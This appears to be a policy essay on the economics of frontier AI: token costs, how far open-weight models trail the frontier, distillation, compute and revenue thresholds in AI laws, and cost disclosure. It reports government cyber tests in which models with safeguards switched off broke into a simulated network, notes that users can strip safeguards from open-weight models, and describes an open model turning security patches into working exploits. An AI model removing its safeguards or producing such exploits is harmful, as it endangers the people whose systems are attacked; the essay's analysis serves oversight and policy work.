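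A model with a higher price per token can still be cheaper to use. In the game-like tests of *Learn2Play Bench* (2026), the open-weight model Kimi K3 scored higher than Claude Sonnet 5. Its tokens were more expensive, but its total cost was lower because it used 0.56 million tokens per episode, compared with 0.73 million for Sonnet 5. A small gain in quality can also be very expensive. On one family of engineering tasks in *PhysDesignBench* (2026), GPT-6 Astra scored 0.417 at $32.98 per task, while GPT-6.1 Sol scored 0.399 at $4.59, about a seventh of the cost.

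#### What $168 measures

AISI's hardest simulated company network, Zero Energy, has no deliberately planted way in. *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (AISI, 2026) reports that both models broke into it in every completed run, and that the older GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time. The median run cost $429 and took 42.6 hours with GPT-6 Astra, compared with $168 and 15.4 hours with GPT-6.2 Astra (Constantin, 2026, *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours*). The fastest run cost about $50.

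These are estimates of the cost of model usage, presumably at list prices. GPT-6.2 Astra's list prices are about a third lower than GPT-6 Astra's for a typical coding agent's mix of tokens, which would reduce $429 to about $290. Reaching $168 would then require using 42% fewer tokens. The saving from lower token use is more durable than the saving from lower prices, which OpenAI can reverse.

A customer who pays list price pays $168 for the run. Serving the same run would cost OpenAI $42 if its prices are four times its serving cost, and $17 if they are ten times. If OpenAI cut Astra's prices by 80%, as it did with Luna's, the customer would pay $34, and a chart of attack costs would show a fivefold fall even if there had been no technical progress.

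Safeguards, rather than price, keep the public from doing this. AISI tested the models with their cyber safeguards switched off, and ordinary customers can't buy that version. With open-weight models, users can remove the safeguards themselves. In October 2026 Epoch AI reported that GLM-5.3, an open-weight model from Zhipu, had turned published security fixes for Firefox into working attacks, at roughly $1,000 each, before users received the update.

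Ignoring cache discounts can distort cost estimates based on list prices even more than the markup does. *CFAgentBench* (2026), a test of agents on construction-finance work, used 9.9 million input tokens and 0.3 million output tokens in a full round. Those tokens would cost $0.78 to $2.98 at open-weight hosts' prices and about $57 at Claude Opus 4.8's list prices, before any cache discount. If nine tenths of the input were cached and billed at a tenth of the normal rate, the $57 would fall to about $17. In AISI's long cyber tests, 100 million tokens cost roughly $85 on Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.6, or 85 cents per million, far below the list price for uncached input.

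### How far behind followers are

Epoch AI combines many benchmarks into one capability index, on which the best open-weight models have trailed the best closed ones by an average of four months since January 2026. In another comparison, Chinese models have trailed American ones by an average of seven months since 2023, with lags ranging from 4 to 14 months. Every model at the frontier in that time has come from the United States.

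AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* measured open models' lag in cyber ability in mid-2026. On short tasks, GLM-5.2, the best open model at the time, matched closed models released four months earlier. On long simulated attacks, it matched closed models released nearly seven months earlier. The post *How far behind are open models?* covers 17 benchmarks and separates public tests from private ones, whose questions developers can't see.

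| Measurement | Lag of open-weight models |
|---|---|
| Epoch AI, general index, since January 2026 | 4 months |
| Epoch AI, furniture-assembly pictures, September 2026 | About 7 months |
| AISI, cyber, models from January to September 2025 | 6 to 10 months |
| AISI, cyber, models from mid-2026 | 4 to 7 months |
| Epoch AI, cyber, October 2026 | 6 to 7 months |
| *How far behind are open models?*, public benchmarks | 4 to 6 months |
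| *How far behind are open models?*, private benchmarks | 8 to 10 months |

Followers lag further behind on private tests than on public ones, which suggests that their public scores are somewhat inflated, perhaps because they tune their models to the public tests. This is also a reason to prefer the longer lag estimates when judging what a model can do outside a benchmark. CAISI, the US government's centre for testing AI models, thought GLM-5.2 probably had the strongest cyber abilities of any open-weight model at its release but was still significantly less capable than the best closed American models. Cloutier, Kan and colleagues (2026) are more impressed by its successor, GLM-5.3. They write in *Are Open Models Catching Up?* that GLM-5.3 and Kimi K3 can do many of the coding jobs that made Anthropic's revenue grow.

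All of these lags measure how long ago the frontier was at the follower's current level. A forecaster wants to know how long the follower will take to reach today's frontier. *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*, by the newsletter writer scaling01, clearly distinguishes the two measures, which can differ a good deal. The four-month lag on Epoch AI's index corresponds to 8 points, and the frontier has risen by 14 points a year since September 2024. A follower that improves at that pace needs about seven months to gain 8 points. The frontier gained them in four because it had recently improved faster than its trend.

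A simple forecast for Zero Energy adds the lag to the release date of the first model that solved it. OpenAI released that model, GPT-6 Astra, in September 2026, so a lag of 4 to 10 months would mean an open-weight model with the same ability arrives between January and July 2027. The early end is doubtful because AISI warned that its measured lag doesn't predict whether open models will repeat the unusually large jumps that closed models made from April 2026.

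### What it costs to follow

The cost of matching an earlier AI result has fallen quickly. *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* (Pilz, Heim and Brown, 2023) gives several examples. Training a program to classify images with 93% accuracy cost over $1,000 in 2017 and $5 in 2021, a 3.8-fold fall each year. GPT-3 cost at least $4.6 million to train in 2020, and two years later the company Mosaic said it could match it for a tenth of the price, a 3.2-fold fall each year. Underlying trends imply a similar rate. Chip performance per dollar doubled about every two years, and better algorithms halved the computation needed for image recognition every nine months, which together would cut costs 3.6-fold each year.

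At that rate, a final training run that costs $390 million, the middle estimate for GPT-4.5, would cost $110 million after one year and $31 million after two. A follower also has to pay for experiments. At the two Chinese labs with published accounts, final runs took between 12% and 23% of research compute, so a $31 million run would imply total research compute spending of $136 million to $250 million. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) treats this continued spending on experiments as evidence that followers still have to test the ideas they copy from the leaders.

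Recent followers have nevertheless done better than the old trend. Epoch AI estimates that GPT-5's final training run took 6.6 × 10²⁵ operations and that of Moonshot's Kimi K2.5, released less than six months later, took 5.8 × 10²⁴. The two scored 150 and 148 on Epoch's index, well within the margin of error. The trend of 3.6-fold a year would give only about a twofold reduction in compute over that period, but the estimates show an 11-fold reduction. GPT-5's figure is speculative, which may account for some of the difference.

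Distillation probably accounts for some of it too. The follower trains its model on a stronger model's answers, so it benefits from research it didn't pay for. Anthropic has accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of doing this with Claude. Epoch AI thinks distillation can cut the compute needed to approach the frontier severalfold, but probably not tenfold.

The answers needed to distil a model are cheap. About 4 billion tokens are enough to distil DeepSeek's R1, and would cost under $9,000 at R1's original output price. MiniMax may have collected 100 billion tokens from Claude. Even if all of them were output at $15 per million, they would have cost $1.5 million, about 1% of what MiniMax spent on research compute. The leading developer's API price therefore does little to deter copying, so it has to rely on detecting and blocking the accounts that do it. Fast Company Middle East describes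 one actor that allegedly sent Google's Gemini more than 100,000 prompts to distil it.

How much distillation appears to save depends on the test. When DeepSeek distilled R1 into a 7-billion-parameter model, the small model scored 92.8% on a set of mathematics problems, against 97.3% for R1. On graduate-level science questions, it scored 49.1%, against 71.5% for R1. Judging by the mathematics alone, reproduction would seem to cost almost nothing. Distillation also can't replace all of the trial-and-error training behind reasoning models, and a lab can keep its strongest model away from followers by not selling it.

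A cheaply trained model may cost more to use. MIRI's *Inference Scaling and the Future of Training Compute Thresholds* estimates that a developer who trains with a tenth of the compute needs about 25 times as much inference to reach the same result. If that held for a follower whose tokens cost an eighth as much as the leader's, each task would cost its users about three times as much. But AISI found that open models cost less per task in two comparisons. On tasks that both models always solved, GLM-5.2 cost $6.12 per task and Claude Opus 4.6 cost $15.17, while DeepSeek's V4-Pro cost $0.28 and Opus 4.5 cost $12.50. These figures use the developers' advertised prices, so they may reflect DeepSeek's pricing as much as its costs. They also leave out every task that the open model sometimes failed, and MIRI found that larger models have their biggest advantage on hard tasks.

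### Why leaders stay ahead

Pilz and colleagues argued in 2023 that the leaders' advantage need not disappear as old capabilities get cheaper. They describe a model's performance as a function of the money invested in training compute. Better chips and algorithms improve that function over time, which has an access effect (a given performance costs less) and a performance effect (a given budget buys more performance). The same advances that let a small developer reach last year's frontier also let a large one reach a new frontier.

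Suppose a leader spends $1 billion on a training run and a follower spends $100 million. With efficiency improving 3.6-fold a year, the follower matches the leader's current model in 1.8 years. By then the leader can train a model with ten times the effective compute for the same $1 billion. If the leader also doubles its budget every two years while the follower's stays fixed, the follower's lag grows by about three months every year. The lead shrinks only where better performance stops being useful, as with recognising handwritten digits, which developers had practically solved by the early 2000s.

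The first version of this model assumes that everyone has the same algorithms, that budgets stay constant and that developers can use only the AI models they train themselves. Pilz and colleagues then relax each assumption. Secret algorithms and growing budgets favour leaders, while APIs, published weights and theft spread capabilities to people who could never afford to train the AI models themselves.

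Later evidence supports both effects. Open-weight models keep surpassing the frontier models of several months earlier, while the frontier keeps advancing. But the lags are much shorter than the simple model implies. Epoch AI estimates a roughly tenfold gap in compute between leaders and followers, which should mean a lag of almost two years, yet measured lags are mostly between four and ten months. Efficiency would have to improve a hundredfold a year to close a tenfold gap in six months on its own. Followers must be benefiting substantially from the leaders' work, through distillation, published research or staff who change jobs, or else their scores overstate their abilities.

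Leaders may be able to widen the gap again. Epoch AI expects them to use their own models to speed up research, and American labs are building data centres that Chinese labs can't match while export controls restrict China's access to chips. The lag also depends on choices that cost estimates don't capture. A follower that can afford to match the frontier may keep its weights private, giving access only to its own customers. Meta called open models the way forward in 2024, was reportedly moving towards closed ones by early 2026, and then said it planned to offer open versions eventually.

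## Using inferred costs in compute-based governance

Several laws use training compute to decide which developers they cover, so a developer that matches an older frontier model with a tenth of the compute is a problem for regulators as well as forecasters. Legislators want to decide coverage early, but nobody can test a model before it is trained, so they use the number of arithmetic operations in training, the developer's spending, and its revenue as proxies for danger.

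A lab can calculate training operations in advance from the number of chips and the length of the run, and models trained with more operations tend to be more capable. A spending test exempts universities and small companies that would struggle to pay for audits. Revenue is the easiest of the three to verify, since companies already report it to tax authorities and investors, but it doesn't measure what any model can do.

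### Thresholds in force and proposed

The European Union's AI Act, adopted in 2024, presumes that a general-purpose model poses "systemic risk" once its training has used more than 10²⁵ operations, including those for fine-tuning and generating synthetic training data. The developer has to notify the European Commission but can argue that its model doesn't pose that risk. The Commission can also designate a model below the threshold as posing systemic risk, for example because of its test results or its number of business users.

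California's SB 1047, a 2024 bill, would have covered models that used more than 10²⁶ operations and cost more than $100 million to train. Developers would have priced the compute at average market cloud rates at the start of training. The California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee (2025) notes that the bill would also have required safeguards and outside audits before release. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it, arguing in part that smaller, specialised models might prove just as dangerous as the most expensive ones. Its successor, SB 53, in force since January 2026, keeps the 10²⁶ threshold and counts later fine-tuning towards it. It drops the cost test and instead places extra duties on developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue.

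New York made the same change. As passed in 2025, its RAISE Act applied to models that used more than 10²⁶ operations and cost more than $100 million in compute, according to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)*. It also covered models that cost more than $5 million and were trained on the outputs of a larger covered model (JD Supra). The amended version, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, replaces these cost tests with California's $500 million revenue figure, according to Cooley's *New York’s Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026).

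Illinois has since passed a similar law, according to AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026). CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* finds that the most demanding state bills failed, while modest ones that mirror what companies already do became law.

The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), a bill introduced in July, again uses spending as a test. It covers every developer that has trained a model with more than 10²⁶ operations and sets two higher tiers by revenue and development spending over the previous 36 months. According to the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026), the middle tier must publish a safety framework and pay for a yearly audit, and the top tier must also submit to continuing assessment by a licensed independent body.

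| Law or bill | Status | Operations | Money |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | In force | 10²⁵ | None |
| SB 1047 (California) | Vetoed in 2024 | 10²⁶ | Training compute over $100 million |
| SB 53 (California) | In force | 10²⁶ | Revenue over $500 million a year for extra duties |
| RAISE Act (New York), as amended | In force from January 2027 | 10²⁶ | Revenue over $500 million a year for extra duties |
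| FRONTIER Act, July 2026 text, middle tier | Proposed | 10²⁶ | Over 36 months, revenue above $50 million and development spending of at least $1 billion |
| FRONTIER Act, July 2026 text, top tier | Proposed | 10²⁶ | Over 36 months, revenue above $5 billion and development spending of at least $10 billion |

Trahan has since revised the FRONTIER Act, and two other federal proposals have followed. Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require government approval before a lab releases an advanced model, and the SAFE AI Act would place government evaluators inside companies (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, *The strongest AI bills yet*, 2026). The SAFE AI Act would also let the government limit "inputs to the development of frontier models", which presumably include compute. The Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs' *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026)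 presents the act as a minimum standard that states can build on.

### Why revenue replaced cost, and what it misses

A revenue test avoids disputes over what a training run cost, but it is slow to reflect a company's growth. Anthropic's revenue was $386 million in 2024, so if SB 53 had applied in 2025, Anthropic would not have counted as a large developer that year, when it released Claude Opus 4. By the time the law took effect in 2026, Anthropic's previous-year revenue was nine times the threshold.

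A lab's revenue also depends on how it records sales through cloud partners. A lab with OpenAI's mix of sales and $400 million of revenue under OpenAI's method would have $560 million under Anthropic's, which would put it above the $500 million threshold.

A lab can also train a powerful model and sell nothing. The FRONTIER Act's higher tiers require both revenue and spending, so such a lab would stay in the lowest tier even if it spent $5 billion on research. It would still have to report safety incidents, but it would not need a published safety framework or an audit.

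### The same run on both sides of $100 million

A dollar threshold on training has a different weakness. Suppose a lab trains a model with exactly 10²⁶ operations on chips that each sustain 4 × 10¹⁴ operations a second, about 40% of an H100's peak. The run takes

10²⁶ ÷ (4 × 10¹⁴ × 3,600) = 69.4 million chip-hours

| Price per chip-hour | Cost of the run | Over $100 million? |
|---|---|---|
| $1 | $69 million | No |
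| $2 | $139 million | Yes |
| $4 | $278 million | Yes |

The run crosses the threshold at $1.44 per GPU-hour. At Lee's range of long-term rents for the H100, $1.75 to $2.50, it costs $122 million to $174 million. In Cottier and colleagues' estimates, counting hardware and energy costs instead of rent roughly halves the total, which would put this run at $61 million to $87 million. A lab that owned its chips and counted only its own costs could therefore conclude that the law didn't apply to it, while a rival that rented identical chips would be covered.

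SB 1047's use of market cloud rates would have removed that difference, but "average market price" is ambiguous because rents depend so much on the contract and the date. At short-term H100 rents, the run would have cost $556 million in 2023 and $139 million by late 2024. At the $5.27 an hour that Anthropic agreed to pay SpaceX in 2026, the run would cost $366 million, although some of those chips are faster than an H100 and would need fewer hours.

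Cost also depends on how efficiently a lab uses its chips. At $1 per chip-hour, a run of 10²⁶ operations costs $185 million at 15% of a chip's peak speed and $79 million at 35%, the two ends of Denain and Wu's range. The law could therefore cover a lab with worse engineers but not a lab with better ones that trained an equally large model.

The threshold also loosens over time. If chip performance per dollar doubles every two years, the $139 million run would cost $98 million one year later. Because SB 1047 required a model to meet both tests, a new model of the same size would no longer be covered, even though its abilities would be the same. Adjusting the threshold for inflation would make this worse by raising it while the price of computation fell.

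Counting only one run also leaves out most development spending. At the ratios Denain and Wu found, a $30 million final run would imply $130 million to $310 million of research compute. The FRONTIER Act instead counts all AI development spending, "without regard to whether such amounts are expensed, capitalized, deducted, or amortized", so amortising research compute, as OpenAI did in 2024, would not change a lab's total.

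The definition still requires separating development costs from serving costs. Suppose a lab has paid $1.6 billion for compute over 36 months and has few other development costs. If 40% of that went to serving, development cost $960 million and the lab falls below the middle tier. At 35%, development cost $1.04 billion and the lab must pay for audits. Cloud credits would also be hard to value.

The definitions don't change which tier the largest labs fall into. OpenAI's audited research spending totaled $27 billion for 2024 and 2025 combined, far above the top tier's $10 billion threshold. The definitions could change the tier of a developer near a boundary, and outsiders usually know least about those developers.

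### When operation counts miss the capability

Rents and accounting choices don't affect operation counts, but the same number of operations yields a more capable model every year. If the computation language models need for a given capability halved every nine months, as it did in image recognition, one that needed 10²⁶ operations would need 10²⁵ two and a half years later.

Existing models already illustrate the problem, using the compute estimates from Epoch AI and Du.

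| Model | Estimated training operations | EU threshold (10²⁵) | US thresholds (10²⁶) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.5 | 3.8 × 10²⁶ | Above | Above |
| GPT-5 | 6.6 × 10²⁵ | Above | Below |
| Kimi K2.5 | 5.8 × 10²⁴ | Below | Below |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 3.3 × 10²⁴ | Below | Below |

The estimate for GPT-5, OpenAI's flagship in August 2025, is speculative. If it is right and includes all the computation the laws count, GPT-5 was below the American threshold, while the older and generally weaker GPT-4.5 was above it. OpenAI would still be a covered developer because of GPT-4.5. Kimi K2.5, which nearly matches GPT-5 on Epoch AI's index, used about a seventeenth as many operations as the American threshold.

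The FRONTIER Act would make this hard to correct. It directs the government to review the thresholds every two years to account for better algorithms and cheaper hardware, but only allows the government to raise them. Raising them would exempt more models that no longer pose a serious risk. Covering a dangerous model trained with 5 × 10²⁵ operations would require lowering them, which would take a new law.

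Copying a model by distillation adds to the difficulty, because generating the training data takes little compute. Generating the roughly 4 billion tokens needed to distil R1 takes about 3 × 10²⁰ operations by Hao and Merrill's formula for serving. The EU's rule counts the generation of synthetic data, but that adds only a thirty-thousandth of the threshold. New York's original $5 million test for distilled models addressed distillation directly, though a regulator would have had to prove which model supplied the answers.

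Running a model with more compute also raises its abilities without adding to the training count, as in AISI's cyber tests with larger token budgets. Suppose, as MIRI estimated, that a developer who trains with a tenth of the compute needs about 25 times as much inference. At $2 a chip-hour, training with 10²⁵ operations instead of 10²⁶ saves $125 million. If the larger model costs $168 per task, as GPT-6.2 Astra did on AISI's hardest network, the smaller one would cost $4,200. The smaller model is cheaper overall until it has run about 31,000 such tasks, so a group that wanted to attack a few dozen targets would prefer it, while a company with millions of customers would prefer the larger one. The ratio may be higher than 25 for tasks this hard.

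For this reason, an operation count is better for choosing which models to test than for deciding which are safe. The EU's power to designate models below its threshold helps, and so would evaluators inside labs, as the SAFE AI Act proposes. California's latest bill, which Attorney General Rob Bonta and state senator Josh Becker introduced on 7 December 2026, may avoid a fixed threshold. *California Bill Would Cap Computing Power for Self-Improving AI* (Focal News, 2026) reports that Becker said it would apply to the five fastest-moving labs.

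### What accounts could add to oversight

Regulators mostly depend on developers to report their own training compute. A compute bill gives regulators a rough check on those reports, because a lab can't have run more operations than its chips could perform in the hours it paid for.

The check works best on small developers. Denain and Wu took a figure of $141 million for research compute from MiniMax's prospectus, which would buy about 70 million chip-hours at $2 each. At 4 × 10¹⁴ operations a second, that is 1.0 × 10²⁶ operations, so MiniMax could have passed the American threshold only by putting all its research compute into a single run. Since final runs took at most about 23% of the money, a declaration that no model came near 10²⁶ would be believable. A regulator can learn almost nothing about Anthropic from the same arithmetic, because its third-quarter compute bill of $9.9 billion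 would pay for about 27 runs of 10²⁶ operations even at SpaceX's high price. But Anthropic is far above every threshold, so a regulator has less need to check whether the law covers it.

Accounts could also help regulators see how much compute goes to research. The California bill would require leading developers to report each month how much computing power they use for safety work and how much for making models more capable. It would also cap the share that goes to recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build more capable successors. Independent evaluators would verify the reports, and audited accounts would give them a total to check the reported amounts against. At the federal level, the Self-Improving AI Monitoring Act would direct CAISI to track how far AI systems are automating AI research (Office of Rep. George Whitesides).

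Current disclosures are not detailed enough to check how a lab says it divides its compute spending between serving and research. If serving took between 20% and 60% of Anthropic's compute bill in the third quarter, research took between $3.9 billion and $7.9 billion, which is too wide a range for such a check. OpenAI, Alphabet and Meta publish even less about their AI compute. The few labs that publish accounts do so months after a training run, when it may be too late for a regulator to intervene.

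Even a complete breakdown of a lab's spending between research and serving customers would not show how it divides its computing power, because labs pay different rates for different chips. Suppose a lab uses 100 million chip-hours to serve customers, on long-term contracts at $2.50 an hour, and another 100 million for research, on short-term contracts at $5.27. Research would use half of the chip-hours but account for 68% of the spending. To enforce a cap on any one use's share of compute, a regulator would need records of chip-hours by chip type, and invoices to check them against.

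A cap on the share of compute used for self-improvement also loosens as a lab grows. A lab capped at 10% can double the compute it uses for self-improvement whenever its total compute doubles, for example because it has more customers to serve. Under the California bill, the state's emergency services office would review the caps every quarter, and it could correct for growth if it also received the labs' compute totals. Somebody would also have to decide whether an experiment that makes a model more reliable, and therefore more useful, counts as safety work.

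### Tokens and barrels of oil

Strauss and O'Reilly, who direct the AI Disclosures Project, want labs to publish figures that would close part of this gap. They base their proposal on the Securities and Exchange Commission's rules for oil and gas producers, which must report how much they produce, the average price they receive and the average cost of producing a barrel, using common definitions. Labs would report the same figures for tokens, with a shared definition of a token, as well as how much of the compute they have contracted for has been delivered and how much is in use.

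They think existing rules already oblige Anthropic to file its missing contracts with cloud suppliers, but that disclosing unit costs would need a new industry standard. The AI Disclosures Project began with accounting standards, the subject of an early essay by O'Reilly that it reposted (AI Disclosures Project, 2025). It later looked at securities law in *Governing AI Through SEC Disclosure* (Strauss, O'Reilly and colleagues, 2025), which takes lessons from the rules on reporting cyberattacks.

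Part of the framework for disclosing token volumes may already exist. The law firm Troutman Pepper Locke advises public companies that buy AI to consider whether the token figures their managers track are key performance indicators that they must disclose. A lab that closely tracks its own token volumes would face much the same question.

Unit costs would be useful for oversight. If a lab reported its token volume and serving cost per token, anyone could multiply the two to get its serving bill, then subtract that from its total compute spending to estimate what it spent on research. Investors could also use these figures to tell whether a fall in compute per dollar of revenue came from lower serving costs or higher prices.

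Labs can object that their costs are trade secrets, because the figures would also be useful to customers and rivals. A customer who knows that tokens priced at $10 cost $4 to serve can negotiate harder, and a rival could use the cost to estimate the size of a model, as MIRI did with prices. Reporting one average for the whole company would protect labs less than it seems to, because a few recent models can bring in most of a lab's revenue, as at Anthropic. But oil producers publish their costs and still compete, and DeepSeek chose to publish its serving cost. A possible compromise is to report the figures only to a regulator or auditor. The FRONTIER Act already allows labs to redact trade secrets from public reports, while the independent bodies that assess the largest developers would see the unredacted records.

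The harder objection is about definitions. Engineers can convert gas into an equivalent amount of oil by its energy content, but there is no such conversion between different kinds of tokens. On the day covered by DeepSeek's disclosure, its compute cost $0.11 per million tokens of all kinds, or $0.52 per million if only output tokens are counted. Cached input made up 44% of all tokens. If a lab's customers switched to agents that resend long histories, its average cost per token would fall without any improvement in its technology.

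Labs also decide how to cut text into tokens. AllMind's *Anthropic IPO Preview* quotes an Anthropic page saying that the tokenizer for Claude 4.7 and later models "produces approximately 30% more tokens for the same text". If the cost of processing a given text stayed the same, the cost per token would fall by 23%. If the cost per token stayed the same, the text would cost 30% more to process and the lab's reported output would rise by 30%. A workable standard would therefore need separate figures for new input, cached input and output, and a fixed sample of text to convert one lab's tokens into another's. It would still leave out differences in quality, which are much greater between tokens from a small model and the strongest model than between two barrels of oil.

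### DeepSeek's figure and the chip controls

Cost claims have already influenced the debate over American controls on exports of advanced AI chips to China. In late January 2025, investors and politicians noticed DeepSeek's figure of under $6 million for training V3 on H800 chips, which were weaker than those American labs could buy. Nvidia's shares fell 17% in a day. Many people compared the cost of that one run with American labs' total spending.

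Opponents of the controls took the low figure as evidence that the controls had failed or even backfired. If a Chinese lab could nearly match the frontier with a few million dollars and second-rate chips, restricting better chips would achieve little. Aravind Srinivas, chief executive of the AI search company Perplexity, said that having to find workarounds had led DeepSeek to build something more efficient. On this view, the controls had led Chinese engineers to use less compute and had reduced American chip makers' sales.

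Dario Amodei drew the opposite conclusion in an essay that month, *On DeepSeek and Export Controls*. He wrote that DeepSeek had nearly matched American models that were seven to ten months older at a much lower cost, but that the difference was far smaller than people were suggesting. He disclosed that Claude 3.5 Sonnet had cost a few tens of millions of dollars to train, and wrote that costs were already falling about fourfold a year. At that rate, a $30 million run would cost about $9.5 million ten months later, so DeepSeek's $5.6 million was less than a factor of two below the trend. He expected labs to spend whatever they saved on larger models, which would make access to chips more important. Amodei runs one of DeepSeek's competitors, so he had a commercial interest in the controls in addition to the security concerns he described.

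Supporters of the controls also pointed to DeepSeek's stock of chips. SemiAnalysis estimated that the company had access to about 50,000 Nvidia chips of the H100's generation. Those chips would supply 438 million chip-hours in a year, and V3's final run used 2.8 million, or 0.6% of that. If the estimate is right, V3's low cost is weak evidence of what DeepSeek could have done without a large stock of chips, some of which it bought before the controls tightened. The estimate also weakens the case that the controls had kept DeepSeek short of hardware.

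The $2 an hour in DeepSeek's calculation is also the wrong price for this argument, because a Chinese lab that can't legally buy more of the best chips can't get all the chips it wants at that price. Another chip-hour may be worth far more to such a lab, as in the earlier example of a lab that has to turn customers away. DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, said in 2024 that the company's problem was the ban on advanced chips, not money. In February 2025, DeepSeek stopped customers from adding credit to their API accounts, citing a shortage of servers.

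The $5.6 million figure supports the claim that export controls can't stop a capable lab from training a model of V3's size, because many companies could get the roughly 2,000 chips needed for the two-month run. Whether the controls limit how many experiments Chinese labs can run, or how many customers they can serve, depends on the total number of chips they can get. The dispute has partly moved to copying models through distillation, which chip controls don't address. In July 2026, members of both parties introduced a bill to help American labs share information about foreign distillation attacks, according to the Office of Sen. Adam Schiff (2026).
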